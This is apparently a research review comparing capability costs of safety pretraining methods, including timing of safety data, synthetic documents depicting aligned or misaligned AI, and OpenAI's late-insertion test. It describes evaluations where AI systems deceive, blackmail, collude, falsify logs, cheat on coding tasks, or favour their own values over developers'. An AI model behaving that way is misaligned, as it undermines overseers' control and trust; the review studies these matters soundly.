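The 60% model has the lowest average, 1.7 points below the 0% model, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.0. Most of the gap again comes from TriviaQA, and without it the gap is 0.8 ± 1.6 points. A developer who chose the 60% start for its safety under ordinary sampling may therefore give up some capability, but the scores can't show how much.

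Sam and colleagues report a spread over five seeds for their classifiers, which are simple logistic regressions trained to tell safe text from unsafe text by a model's internal activations. The chart captions refer to a standard deviation over "5 training runs", which, according to the appendix, were runs of the classifier rather than pretraining runs. In the safety tests, they averaged over five generated samples from each model. The capability table has no error bars, and each row appears to come from a single pretraining run.

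Each run used 32 H100s, an NVIDIA data-centre chip, for six to seven days, or roughly 5,000 chip-hours. Five runs for each of the four settings would have taken about 100,000 chip-hours.

### No model trained on raw text

The capability table also lacks a model trained on raw text. The researchers trained all four models on data they had filtered or altered for safety. The scores can be used to compare the interventions with one another and with filtering, but not to establish parity with ordinary pretraining. If a raw-text model had averaged 39% under the same conditions, the four models would have scored 1.8 to 3.4 points below it, and the differences among them would be the same.

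Sam and colleagues might have been able to add this comparison without another pretraining run, because the SafeLM project had already produced models trained on raw data. Evaluating a model requires only one GPU.

The scores also don't show how the harm tag and SafeBeam affect capability, a question left open by the SafeLM experiments. Sam and colleagues trained models with and without the tag, but the capability table lists scores only by starting point. They ran the benchmarks with their testing program's default settings, so the scores reflect ordinary generation. There are still no benchmark scores with SafeBeam, the procedure for which they recommend starting the safety data at 0%.

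They did test how SafeBeam affects helpfulness, using harmless requests from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. Under SafeBeam, the models with an earlier start refused slightly more of these requests, but a larger share of their answers was helpful. Some replies stopped short because the model produced the harm tag. A developer could replace these with a standard refusal, but the user would still not get an answer to a harmless question. With ordinary sampling, the 0% and 20% models complied slightly more often than the others, so the slight increase in refusals appears only with SafeBeam.

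### The same recipe in two papers

Two of the four settings have close counterparts among the SafeLM models. The 0% setting follows the full SafeLM recipe, and the 100% setting corresponds to SafeLM's score-0 model. The table shows the scores Maini and colleagues published in 2025 next to the new ones.

| Benchmark | Safe-only, 2025 | Safe-only, 2026 | Safety data throughout, 2025 | Safety data throughout, 2026 |
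|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 46.4% | 42.9% | 45.8% | 42.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.2% | 21.6% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| GSM8K | 5.7% | 4.9% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 39.6% | 42.8% | 40.2% | 42.6% |
| PIQA | 75.2% | 75.1% | 76.3% | 76.6% |
| TriviaQA | 34.6% | 6.0% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| Winogrande | 58.6% | 59.4% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
| Average of these seven | 40.0% | 36.1% | 40.1% | 37.2% |
| Average without TriviaQA | 41.0% | 41.1% | 41.3% | 41.3% |

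Excluding TriviaQA, the two sets of results have almost the same averages. The TriviaQA scores fell by 29 and 21 points, although the models had the same size, token budget and source data. Such a large loss of knowledge is implausible with hardly any change elsewhere.

The number of worked examples in the prompt is the most likely cause. Sam and colleagues used the default settings of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program for running benchmarks, with five worked examples before each GSM8K question and none before the questions of the other six tests. Maini and colleagues report their tests and scores but not the number of examples, so this explanation is an inference.

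A trivia question on its own doesn't show a base model that a name or a date is enough. The model may write a long sentence or carry on with another question, and a program that looks for an exact match can mark a correct answer as wrong. Worked examples show the model the expected form. *Common pitfalls*, in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation, lists what to check when a score is unexpected, starting with the output type, the number of examples, the prompt and the filter that extracts the answer, in that order.

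Scores for other models also suggest that TriviaQA measures more than knowledge. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that the base model SmolLM2-1.7B, which has SafeLM's architecture, scored 38.8% on TriviaQA, while the base model Falcon3-7B, about four times as large, scored 11.1%. But on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Falcon3-7B scored 37.2% and SmolLM2-1.7B scored 25.2%. Falcon3-7B may have seen less trivia in training, but the way it formats its answers probably explains part of the TriviaQA gap.

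The lack of worked examples may also explain the CommonsenseQA scores, which are close to the 20% expected from guessing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that models without worked examples failed several multiple-choice questions that they had answered correctly in free form. The researchers called this poor calibration to the task at smaller scales and switched to five examples.

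If the answer format explains the low TriviaQA scores, it could also explain part of the 0% model's lead. That model was trained on the most refusal dialogues and rewritten conversations, in which a reply directly follows a question, so it may have become more likely to answer bare questions without having learned more facts. This explanation fits the 2025 results, where the model with safety data throughout scored 1.3 points below the safe-only model on TriviaQA and 1.0 point below it on GSM8K.

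The 60% model's TriviaQA score counts against this explanation. It was no higher than the safe-only model's, even though the 60% model saw the same kinds of text for its last 240 billion tokens, which should be enough to learn a format. Running the released SafeLM model on TriviaQA with no examples and with five would show how much the format matters. If the score fell from about 33% to about 13%, the number of examples would explain the difference between the two papers.

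The recipe with safety data throughout scored 4.7% on GSM8K in one paper and 7.4% in the other. This 2.7-point gap for nominally the same recipe is slightly larger than the 2.5-point gain that Sam and colleagues found from starting the safety data early. Test settings, the harm tag or variation between runs could each have caused the gap.

The published averages for the full recipe, 42.9% in 2025 and 37.2% in 2026, are not directly comparable. About half of the drop of almost six points arises because Sam and colleagues left out two tests, MMLU and ARC-Easy, and TriviaQA accounts for nearly all the rest. Sharing a training recipe also doesn't guarantee using the same test settings. Both groups took their training settings from SmolLM2, whose developers used a different testing program, lighteval, and by default gave no worked examples, according to *SmolLM2* (2025).

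Leaving out ARC-Easy also makes a loss harder to detect. The 2025 model with safety data throughout scored 76.4% on it, or 69% after correction for guessing, which left more room for a visible drop than any of the seven remaining tests. Leaving out MMLU matters less for this purpose because scores were barely above chance, but it was the only test on which the full recipe's gain over raw data had exceeded the margin of error.

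The 2025 raw-data model is a rough substitute for the missing baseline. It averaged 41.1% on the six tests other than TriviaQA, and the four models of Sam and colleagues averaged between 40.5% and 41.3%, so a large loss on those tests is unlikely. This comparison can't show that the scores match to within a point, because the margin of error is about ±1.6 points even if the test settings were identical, and they may not have been. For both recipes, ARC-Challenge scores were about three points lower in 2026 than in 2025, and OpenBookQA scores were two to three points higher. Each shift is within its margin of error, but a change in test settings would also shift both recipes' scores in the same direction.

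### Timing and amount

The experiment changes both when the safety data starts and how much of it a model sees, because all the models train for the same total number of tokens and an earlier start leaves more of them for safety data. If the mix stayed the same after it was introduced, the 0% model received two and a half times as much synthetic text as the 60% model. The 0% model also spent less of its training on safe-only text, from which the filter had removed whole subjects.

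Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They reply that their main effects do not rise steadily with the amount of safety data, since the models with the most were not consistently the safest, and they take this as a sign that timing has an effect apart from quantity. This is reasonable for safety but not conclusive, because a moderate amount of safety data might work best regardless of when in training it appears, which would produce the same pattern.

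For capability, the reply does not help, because the scores on the two written tests do follow the amount fairly closely.

| Tokens from the mix with safety data | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 6.0% |
| 240 billion | 5.5% | 5.8% |
| 480 billion | 6.1% | 10.0% |
| 600 billion | 7.4% | 12.7% |

The researchers' explanation, that the models learn efficiently from high-quality synthetic text, also mainly concerns the amount of that text. Rewritten lessons about harmless subjects might raise the scores just as much. More synthetic text would therefore explain the improvement in two scores at least as well as an earlier start would.

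A fifth model could separate the effect of the amount of safety data from the effect of its timing. It would train on the mix with safety data for the first 240 billion tokens and on safe-only text for the remaining 360 billion, the same amounts as the existing 60% model but in the opposite order. If it also scored about 6% on TriviaQA, the 0% model's gain would more likely come from the amount of safety data. A clearly higher score would favour timing, if a repeated run confirmed it. Minder and colleagues later used a similar control, training their early and late models to predict exactly the same set of tokens.

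## Early 2026: Synthetic documents about well-behaved AI in 6.9-billion-parameter models

SafeLM's developers rewrote text about harm done by people, whereas Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied pretraining text about AI itself. Much of this text, from science fiction to research on AI risk, describes AI systems that deceive people or seize power. The researchers suspected that a model trained on it is more likely to behave that way when a prompt tells it that it is an AI, an effect known as self-fulfilling misalignment. If so, synthetic alignment documents, in which AI systems behave well, should have the opposite effect.

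The paper found a large safety gain and described the loss of capability as a "minimal safety tax". But in its scores, the effect on capability depends on when the synthetic documents were added and to which corpus.

### Filtering and adding text about AI

All the models have 6.9 billion parameters. They trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM, a cleaned web corpus, and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The midtraining mix included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the test format.

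The researchers varied the text about AI:

- The unfiltered model is the baseline. Its pretraining came from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by O'Brien and other colleagues, and Tice and colleagues added the midtraining.
- For the filtered model, a keyword list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining documents and 7.9% of the midtraining documents. The researchers replaced these with repeats of other documents.
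- The "aligned" models also trained on synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and decides against the harmful action.
- The "misaligned" models trained on similar documents in which the AI takes the harmful action.

Several language models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote 14.9 million such documents, totaling about 11 billion tokens. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film summaries.

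The researchers varied when they added the documents. In the "throughout" models, the documents made up about 1% of all training text, or 5.5 billion tokens. The "midtraining" models trained on 500 million tokens of them, during midtraining only. The "final" models trained on an extra billion tokens after midtraining, half from the synthetic documents and half repeated from the midtraining mix.

By the 6ND estimate, one model took

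C = 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) = 2.3 × 10²² operations,

nearly four times as many as SafeLM. The researchers put the cost at about 20,000 H100 hours, or $35,000, including post-training. Adding 1% more text raises the training compute by only 1%, and generating about a billion synthetic tokens cost some $500. In money and compute, then, the safety tax really is minimal.

### Misaligned choices before and after post-training

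The researchers measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each of which describes a situation and offers an AI two actions. In one question, the AI can make its successor loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the questions, basing 2,671 on articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents cover the situations in the questions based on articles and podcasts, but not those in the textbook questions.

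The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for article questions after post-training, the first with no system prompt and the second with one that calls the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Model | Base, articles | Base, textbook | Post-trained, no system prompt | Post-trained, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
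| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Misaligned, throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Aligned, throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |
| Aligned, midtraining | 6% | 4% | 24% | 14% |
| Aligned, final | 1% | 1% | 15% | 9% |

The abstract's fall from 45% to 9% was measured in base models, but the researchers published capability scores only for post-trained models. The matching safety result for post-trained models is a fall from 35% to 13%, or from 34% to 9% with the system prompt. This mismatch matters less than the one in the SafeLM paper because here the post-trained models also became much safer.

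The gain on the textbook questions shows that the models had not just memorised answers, but it does not extend to every kind of misalignment. When the researchers finetuned four of the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, including the one given aligned documents throughout training.

### The capability scores

The researchers gave the post-trained models seven tests, three of which are new to this report. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions such as a word limit, PopQA consists of short factual questions, and CUTE tests the handling of individual letters and words. The table gives scores in per cent, with averages recalculated to one decimal place.

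| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 62 | 11 | 33 | 49.3 |
| Filtered | 53 | 83 | 35 | 65 | 61 | 10 | 28 | 47.9 |
| Aligned, throughout | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 62 | 10 | 31 | 44.7 |
| Aligned, midtraining | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 62 | 11 | 32 | 47.1 |
| Aligned, final | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 61 | 10 | 32 | 47.4 |

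The recalculated averages agree with the published ones, which are 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.47 and 0.47. Tice and colleagues describe the loss as at most 4 percentage points, which is the difference between the rounded averages. The loss calculated from the individual scores is 4.6 points for the model with aligned documents throughout, 2.1 for midtraining and 1.9 for the final billion tokens. The individual scores are also rounded, so these differences could be off by a few tenths of a point.

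If the models' answers are independent, the 95% interval on each difference is about ±1.2 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from IFEval, which has only about 540 prompts. All three losses are larger than the noise from the choice of questions, although the two smaller ones exceed it only modestly. The researchers measured a loss that they judged to be minor, rather than finding parity.

ARC-Easy and PIQA account for about two thirds of the loss in the model trained with synthetic documents throughout. Scores on both fell by 11 points (±2.3 for ARC-Easy and ±3.1 for PIQA). A PIQA score of 55% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Here are the scores on the three multiple-choice tests after correction for guessing.

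| Benchmark | Unfiltered | Aligned, throughout | Aligned, midtraining | Aligned, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 32% | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| ARC-Easy | 80% | 65% | 77% | 77% |
| MMLU | 37% | 35% | 29% | 29% |

On this scale, the model trained with the documents throughout scored over two thirds lower than the baseline on PIQA and nearly a fifth lower on ARC-Easy. With the three tests corrected, its average over all seven was 6.8 points below the baseline's, a drop of about 16% that is hard to call minimal.

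The PIQA score probably measures more than knowledge of the physical world, however. Even the baseline's 66% is low for a model of this size. The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 76.9% after training on less than half as many tokens. Tice and colleagues adjusted the sampling temperature for their tests, which suggests their models had to write out an answer. A model that favours the first option would then lose points regardless of what it knows. The researchers presented the options for the misalignment questions in both orders to cancel out this bias, but they don't mention doing this for PIQA.

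Still, the model with aligned documents throughout picked the misaligned option only 13% of the time when the order was balanced. It could clearly choose between two options by their content, so a general inability to answer two-option questions doesn't explain its PIQA score. Scoring the same model by answer probabilities would show how much of the drop comes from lost knowledge.

MMLU follows a different pattern. It fell by only 2 points with documents throughout, but by 6 points with late insertion, five times the margin of error. The researchers describe MMLU as "largely consistent" and take this as a sign that factual recall did not obviously suffer. That description fits the model with documents throughout, but the late models lost about a fifth of their measured ability when scores are corrected for guessing.

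PopQA, the other test of factual recall, barely changed in any of these models. Its scores were low, but it has enough questions that a loss of a fifth would have been visible. The MMLU drop may therefore come more from how the late models answer questions than from lost knowledge. MMLU was the only multiple-choice test that the researchers gave without worked examples. The lack of worked examples is also the most likely reason that TriviaQA scores in Sam and colleagues' experiments were more than 20 points lower than in the SafeLM paper.

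### The same documents with the opposite message

Adding aligned documents might lower a model's capability because of their message, for example by making the model too cautious. Any large batch of synthetic text about AI might also have this effect. The misaligned models help to separate these causes, because their training documents match the aligned ones in format, subject and quantity, but show the AI making the opposite choice. An appendix gives their scores, along with those of models trained on filtered text plus aligned documents.

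| Model | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | PopQA | CUTE | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned, throughout | 51 | 80 | 37 | 54 | 65 | 9 | 26 | 46.0 |
| Misaligned, midtraining | 53 | 84 | 36 | 58 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 47.9 |
| Misaligned, final | 52 | 85 | 38 | 63 | 62 | 10 | 32 | 48.9 |
| Filtered + aligned, throughout | 53 | 84 | 24 | 66 | 59 | 11 | 30 | 46.7 |
| Filtered + aligned, midtraining | 52 | 79 | 34 | 69 | 64 | 9 | 32 | 48.4 |
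| Filtered + aligned, final | 52 | 79 | 36 | 64 | 63 | 9 | 31 | 47.7 |

The next table compares each average with that of the model trained on the same underlying text without synthetic documents. Each difference again has an interval of about ±1.2 points.

| Text and documents | Throughout | Midtraining | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered + aligned | −4.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Unfiltered + misaligned | −3.3 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
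| Filtered + aligned | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

Models trained with misaligned documents throughout lost 3.3 points, about 70% of the loss with aligned documents. Most of the loss in the unfiltered models therefore seems unrelated to whether the documents portrayed AI as aligned or misaligned. This is clearest on PIQA, where the scores with aligned and misaligned documents were 55% and 54% when the documents were used throughout training, both 58% when they were used in midtraining, and both 63% when they were used at the end.

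The filtered models were trained on the same aligned documents, yet their PIQA scores ranged from 64% to 69%, close to or above the filtered baseline's 65%. This also makes it less likely that synthetic text about AI generally damages the ability PIQA measures, though the damage could depend on the presence of ordinary text about AI.

The late drop in MMLU, by contrast, occurred only with aligned documents. At the same two points in training, the misaligned models scored 53% and 52%. On filtered text, MMLU stayed at 52% even with aligned documents. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop, because two models had the same low score of 47%. Their written answers would show whether they were wrong or merely in an unexpected form.

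GSM8K is the benchmark on which the message of the documents itself is most likely to have lowered capability. Aligned documents throughout training lowered the score by 5 points on unfiltered text and by 11 on filtered text, with intervals of about ±3.6 points, while misaligned documents raised it by 2. SafeLM's GSM8K score also dropped when its developers added refusals and moral education. However, none of these experiments was repeated, and Sam and colleagues found the opposite trend, so the effect is not established, though the results are a reason to repeat the test. Tice and colleagues do not discuss the possible effect.

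For a developer, adding the documents in the final billion tokens looks more attractive than adding them throughout. After post-training, the two models were about equally safe (15% against 13%, or 9% each with the system prompt), but the late model's measured capability loss was less than half as large, and it needed only a tenth of the documents. The final phase also raised the learning rate again, which could reduce capability by itself, but the misaligned model that went through the same phase lost only 0.4 points. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a subsequent test of late insertion in one of OpenAI's models.

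### The researchers' explanations

Tice and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the losses. DCLM's developers had optimised it for a set of benchmarks that includes MMLU, ARC-Easy, GSM8K and PIQA, so any addition could move the mix away from its optimum. The scores fit this at first sight, since the model with documents throughout lost 32 points across the seven tests, 29 of them on those four.

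But the other three tests were poor at detecting a loss. IFEval has an interval of almost ±6 points, and PopQA scores were low from the start. The filtered model is stronger evidence against the explanation. Filtering replaced over 9% of the pretraining documents, a far larger change than the 1% of added text, and none of the four scores fell by more than 2 points.

Even if the explanation is right, the loss would be partly real. It would overstate the damage to general ability, but developers usually tune their data on benchmarks and would face the same problem. Researchers could test the explanation by adding 1% of synthetic documents on an unrelated subject, written by the same language models. If scores fell as much on the four tuned benchmarks but not on other sensitive tests, the tuned corpus would be the likely cause.

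The researchers also point out that the models with synthetic documents throughout were trained on text in a different order from the baseline. If the order caused the loss, the loss would be an artefact, because a different shuffle without any synthetic documents could have caused it too. This explanation fits the recovery of ARC-Easy in the late models, which share the baseline's pretraining. It might also explain why aligned and misaligned documents had the same effect on PIQA, if the two models in each pair shared a data order.

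Pretraining order can't explain the MMLU drop, which was largest in the models that share the baseline's pretraining. Retraining the baseline in the order used for the aligned model would test the effect of order directly, but that takes a full run. Repeating only midtraining and post-training with a new shuffle could test part of the explanation with about a tenth of the compute. If the baseline's PIQA score then fell from 66% to about 58%, the added documents would not be the cause of the same drop in the midtraining models.

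Every model comes from a single run. Tice and colleagues say that pretraining was too expensive for them to measure how much scores vary between identical runs. In their limitations section, however, they describe training as "surprisingly stable across seeds", and if that holds for these scores, chance can't account for drops of 11 points. The seed variance that Madaan and colleagues measured on PIQA would also produce a difference of only about a point between two runs, but they tested base models, and scores may vary more after post-training.

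Six of the nine comparisons use the same baseline, which makes this problem worse. The baseline's average is the highest of all eleven models. If it happened to score unusually well after post-training, all six models trained on unfiltered text with synthetic documents would appear to have lost capability.

Repeating post-training takes little compute. It uses about 4 billion tokens of example conversations, followed by 30 GPU-hours of training on preference data. Based on the compute used for a full run, one repeat would take under 200 GPU-hours, or about 1% of the total. Ten repeats each for the baseline and the aligned models would show whether the 2-point losses from late insertion exceed the random variation from post-training. These repeats are missing, and the compute needed for pretraining doesn't explain why, since they would reuse the pretrained models.

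### No capability scores for the base models

It is unclear at which stage the losses arose, because the appendices report personality tests and misalignment rates for the base models but no capability scores. A model could have learned less during pretraining, or it could have learned just as much and then responded differently to post-training, as the models of Yang and Park did. The second kind of loss might be easier to repair with different post-training data.

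The researchers also tested checkpoints every 2,000 steps (about 8.4 billion tokens) during midtraining, but the published curves show only misalignment and the bias towards the first option. Running the benchmarks on those checkpoints would show whether the aligned models were behind from the start of midtraining or fell behind later. It would also give a rough idea of the noise in each test.

Misalignment rates came close to their final values early in midtraining, so the researchers suspect that much less synthetic text would be enough. If the loss of capability grows with the amount of text, using less might keep most of the safety gain while reducing that loss. The researchers did not publish a comparison of different amounts at the same point in training.

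### The December version and its critics

Cam Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues first published *Alignment Pretraining* as a forum post on 21 December 2025 (Cam, Puria et al., 2025). The February 2026 revision reports a substantially different experiment. A version of the paper later appeared as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

| | December 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
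| Synthetic text | 0.56 million documents, about 1 billion tokens | 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens |
| Aligned documents per question | 123 | 2,815 |
| Time of insertion in the main models | Midtraining | Throughout |
| Main aligned model | Filtered text | Unfiltered text |
| Misaligned choices, baseline → aligned | 41% → 4% | 45% → 9% |
| Capability scores | None | Seven tests |

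For the main aligned model in the December version, the researchers both filtered the training text and added aligned documents. Several readers asked for a model with the added documents but without the filtering. The researchers replied that a flawed preliminary run looked promising and that a proper one was under way. The February revision includes the resulting model and makes it the main one, on the reasonable ground that developers would find skipping the filtering more practical.

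The change also affected the capability results. The closest February counterpart to the December model, which used filtered text and aligned documents in midtraining, averaged 48.4% and showed no loss against the filtered baseline. The new main model, which used unfiltered text and aligned documents throughout, had the largest loss.

One reader asked whether the safety gain came from the documents' content or from their use early in training, and guessed that finetuning an ordinary model on the same documents might work about as well. The researchers replied that they planned to compare different stages of training, and that developers may want to reserve the last part for capabilities because later finetuning often degrades them. Results from the midtraining and final models in the February revision largely support the reader's guess about safety, and the average capability scores don't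 support the worry that adding the documents late degrades capabilities.

The same reader suspected that the documents worked mainly because they resembled the test questions. In a side experiment, stories about virtuous AI characters had reduced misaligned choices much less. The researchers attributed this to the stories being mostly plot and scenery, with little direct description of how an AI should behave. In the February appendix, they concede that similarity to the questions may be the main reason the documents worked. This also matters for the safety tax, because a broader set of documents might have to be much larger to work, and its effect on capability is unknown.

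A reader also argued that filtering out all text about AI would leave a model without the context to judge which AI actions are good or bad. The researchers agreed that filtering could do harm and said they did not expect to recommend it. They thought the most important side effect might be that models would understand AI much less well, making them worse at helping with alignment research or advising policymakers.

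None of the seven tests would clearly reveal a loss of knowledge about AI. The filter removed documents that mention machine learning, transformers or AI companies, but machine learning is only one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so even a complete loss of knowledge in that subject would barely change the total. The filtered model's unchanged 53% on MMLU is therefore weak evidence that filtering left knowledge about AI intact. A separate score for that subject, or a short test on AI safety, would check for the loss without another training run.

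The researchers also withdrew one of the December findings. They had reported that further training on harmless tasks undid much of the post-training, moving models back towards their earlier misalignment rates. The pattern disappeared with far more data, and Cam and colleagues added a note saying they had mostly been interpreting noise. The original pattern had looked clear in four models with one run each, and many of the differences in the capability table arose in the same way.

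## Spring 2026: Alignment documents added late to production-scale models

Tice and colleagues post-trained their models on example conversations and preference data. Commercial developers usually add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI tested whether the effects of synthetic alignment documents survive that stage. The first author, Tomek Korbak, had led the 2023 experiments with control tokens.

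### Three versions of one model

The researchers started from a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They do not give its number of parameters. They made three versions:

- The aligned version trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which an AI chooses the aligned action. The documents came from the dataset of Tice and colleagues.
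- The misaligned version trained on as many documents in which the AI makes the opposite choice.
- The baseline skipped this step.

All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning problems with checkable answers. The researchers left out safety training so it could not mask or amplify the documents' effect.

The baseline received no ordinary text in place of the documents, so it trained on 340 million fewer tokens. The misaligned version is therefore the better control for the amount of added text. The researchers also did not mix the documents with ordinary text. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) later mixed the two in equal amounts in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, partly to keep their model from forgetting what it had learned. Without such a mix, a loss of capability seems more likely, so a well-supported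 finding of parity would be more valuable.

### What 198 questions can detect

After post-training, the researchers tested the models' capabilities on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and CodeForces 2408, a set of programming-contest problems. OpenAI reports that all three models scored as expected for their size and training compute, and "don't differ significantly from each other in terms of general capabilities".

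The post contains no scores for either test, no error bars and no number of attempts per question. A reader can't tell which model was ahead or by how much, but can estimate how large a difference GPQA Diamond would have missed. If two models each answer about 75% of the questions correctly, once per question and independently, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 198) = 0.0435, or 4.35 points.

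The 95% interval is about ±8.5 points, so a drop from 75% to 67% would not be statistically significant. Even two identical scores would support only the claim that the true scores are within about seven points of each other.

Repeated sampling would narrow the interval. The variance of a model's score is

(V + S/K) / n

where n is the number of questions and K the number of answers per question. V measures how much the model's chance of success differs between questions, and S is the average variance from sampling an answer to one question. More answers reduce only the second term.

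Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. Its average score is 75%, V is 0.0625 and S is 0.125. The paired rows below assume that exactly the same questions are difficult for both models.

| Answers per question | Comparison | 95% interval on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | ±8.5 points |
| 1 | Paired | ±7.0 points |
| 10 | Independent | ±5.4 points |
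| 10 | Paired | ±2.2 points |

Separately trained models won't agree completely, so a realistic interval with ten paired answers is between ±2.2 and ±5.4 points. OpenAI may well have sampled many answers and obtained a fairly narrow interval, but without the numbers we know only that the researchers detected no difference.

These intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because each version was trained only once. O'Brien and colleagues repeated reinforcement learning with different seeds and found that misaligned behaviour appeared at widely different points in different runs, while instruction-following improved steadily in all of them. If reasoning is as consistent across runs as instruction-following, having a single run is less of a problem for the capability comparison than for the alignment results.

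The choice of tests is a more serious limitation, because GPQA Diamond and programming contests measure abilities close to those the reinforcement learning had trained. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, the largest losses were on PIQA, ARC-Easy and MMLU. OpenAI reports no test of everyday knowledge, factual recall or instruction-following, so a loss in any of these could have gone unnoticed.

### Alignment after reinforcement learning

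The effect of the documents on alignment depended on how closely a test resembled them.

| Tests | Aligned against misaligned documents | Comparison with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Two-option questions about AI dilemmas | Aligned version better, with a smaller gap on the textbook questions | Baseline in between |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, each version better on one | Both versions equal to the baseline or better |
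| Agent tasks | No consistent difference | Averages not significantly different |

The chat tests included deception, blackmail and compliance with OpenAI's rules for its models. The aligned version did better on blackmail, but the misaligned version, whose documents had shown AI systems behaving badly, did better on a benchmark of difficult moral trade-offs. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model, which then learned good behaviour more easily during reinforcement learning. That would explain why the message of the documents mattered so little in chat.

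In the agent tasks, models could secretly break rules or cheat on coding problems that had no honest solution. The aligned version did best on two of these evaluations, about collusion and falsified logs, and worst on one about checking a long document.

The result on capability is weak evidence about how much an effective intervention would reduce capability. Most of the benefit specific to aligned documents had disappeared in the more realistic tests, and training that barely changes a model's behaviour will probably barely change its benchmark scores too. OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but using more tokens, or documents with a more lasting effect, could also reduce capability more.

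It is unclear why the benefit faded. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, it persisted through supervised and preference training, both of which included safety data. OpenAI changed the model, the post-training and the safety data at the same time, so its experiment cannot show that reinforcement learning was the cause.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) varied the training method more directly. They trained a model on documents about a charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, then on assignments in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. With supervised examples, the documents raised the rate at which the model followed the charter by 34% when the two later conflicted. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference from a control model was only 8%. When the researchers allowed the model to reason,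 it sometimes quoted the charter but still chose the cheaper crew.

### Reinforcement learning as a repair

Equal scores after reinforcement learning could mean that the documents never reduced the model's ability, or that they did and later training restored it. Reinforcement learning on mathematics rewards correct solutions, so it could plausibly make up for a loss like the one on GSM8K in some of the 6.9-billion-parameter models. It could also correct poor answer formats, which may explain part of those models' MMLU losses. It is much less likely to restore forgotten facts that none of its problems require.

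A repair also takes compute. The scores below are invented.

| Reinforcement learning steps | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 34% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 60% |
| 2,000 | 73% | 71% |
| 2,500 | 74% | 73% |
| 4,000 | 75% | 75% |

The model trained on the documents needed 25% more steps of reinforcement learning than the other model to reach 73% (2,500 versus 2,000). After 4,000 steps, the documents do not appear to have lowered the score.

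This compute could easily exceed that used to train on the documents themselves. By the 6ND estimate, training a model with N parameters on 340 million tokens takes about 2.0 × 10⁹ × N operations. Reinforcement learning uses roughly 2N operations to write each token and another 6N to learn from it, so the same compute covers only 255 million tokens of attempted solutions, or 51,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Discarded attempts and answer checking also use compute, so the true number of attempts would be lower.

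OpenAI's charts show alignment scores throughout reinforcement learning, so the researchers had intermediate checkpoints. Running GPQA Diamond on those checkpoints, including the ones from before reinforcement learning, would show whether the aligned version started behind and how long it took to catch up.

Developers could also use the compute to train for alignment directly. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, 2026) describes OpenAI models that learned beneficial behaviour through reinforcement learning. Training limited to health questions also reduced deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in other areas. A fair test of alignment documents would compare a model trained on them with one that received the same amount of compute for this kind of reinforcement learning, and measure the capability of both.

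### Animal-welfare documents

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether training on documents could give a model a specific value. In each experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, on roughly 2,500 to 5,400 documents. Many of these linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

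The main measure was ANIMA, a set of 26 questions. Another language model graded the answers on 13 criteria, such as whether an answer considers the interests of the animals involved. A model trained on documents scored 76.8%, compared with 40.4% for one trained on questions and answers about animals. The comparison favours the documents because they supplied about 5.1 million tokens of training signal, while the questions and answers supplied 0.2 million. Further training on unrelated instructions removed the difference in scores.

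| Unrelated training examples | Documents | Questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

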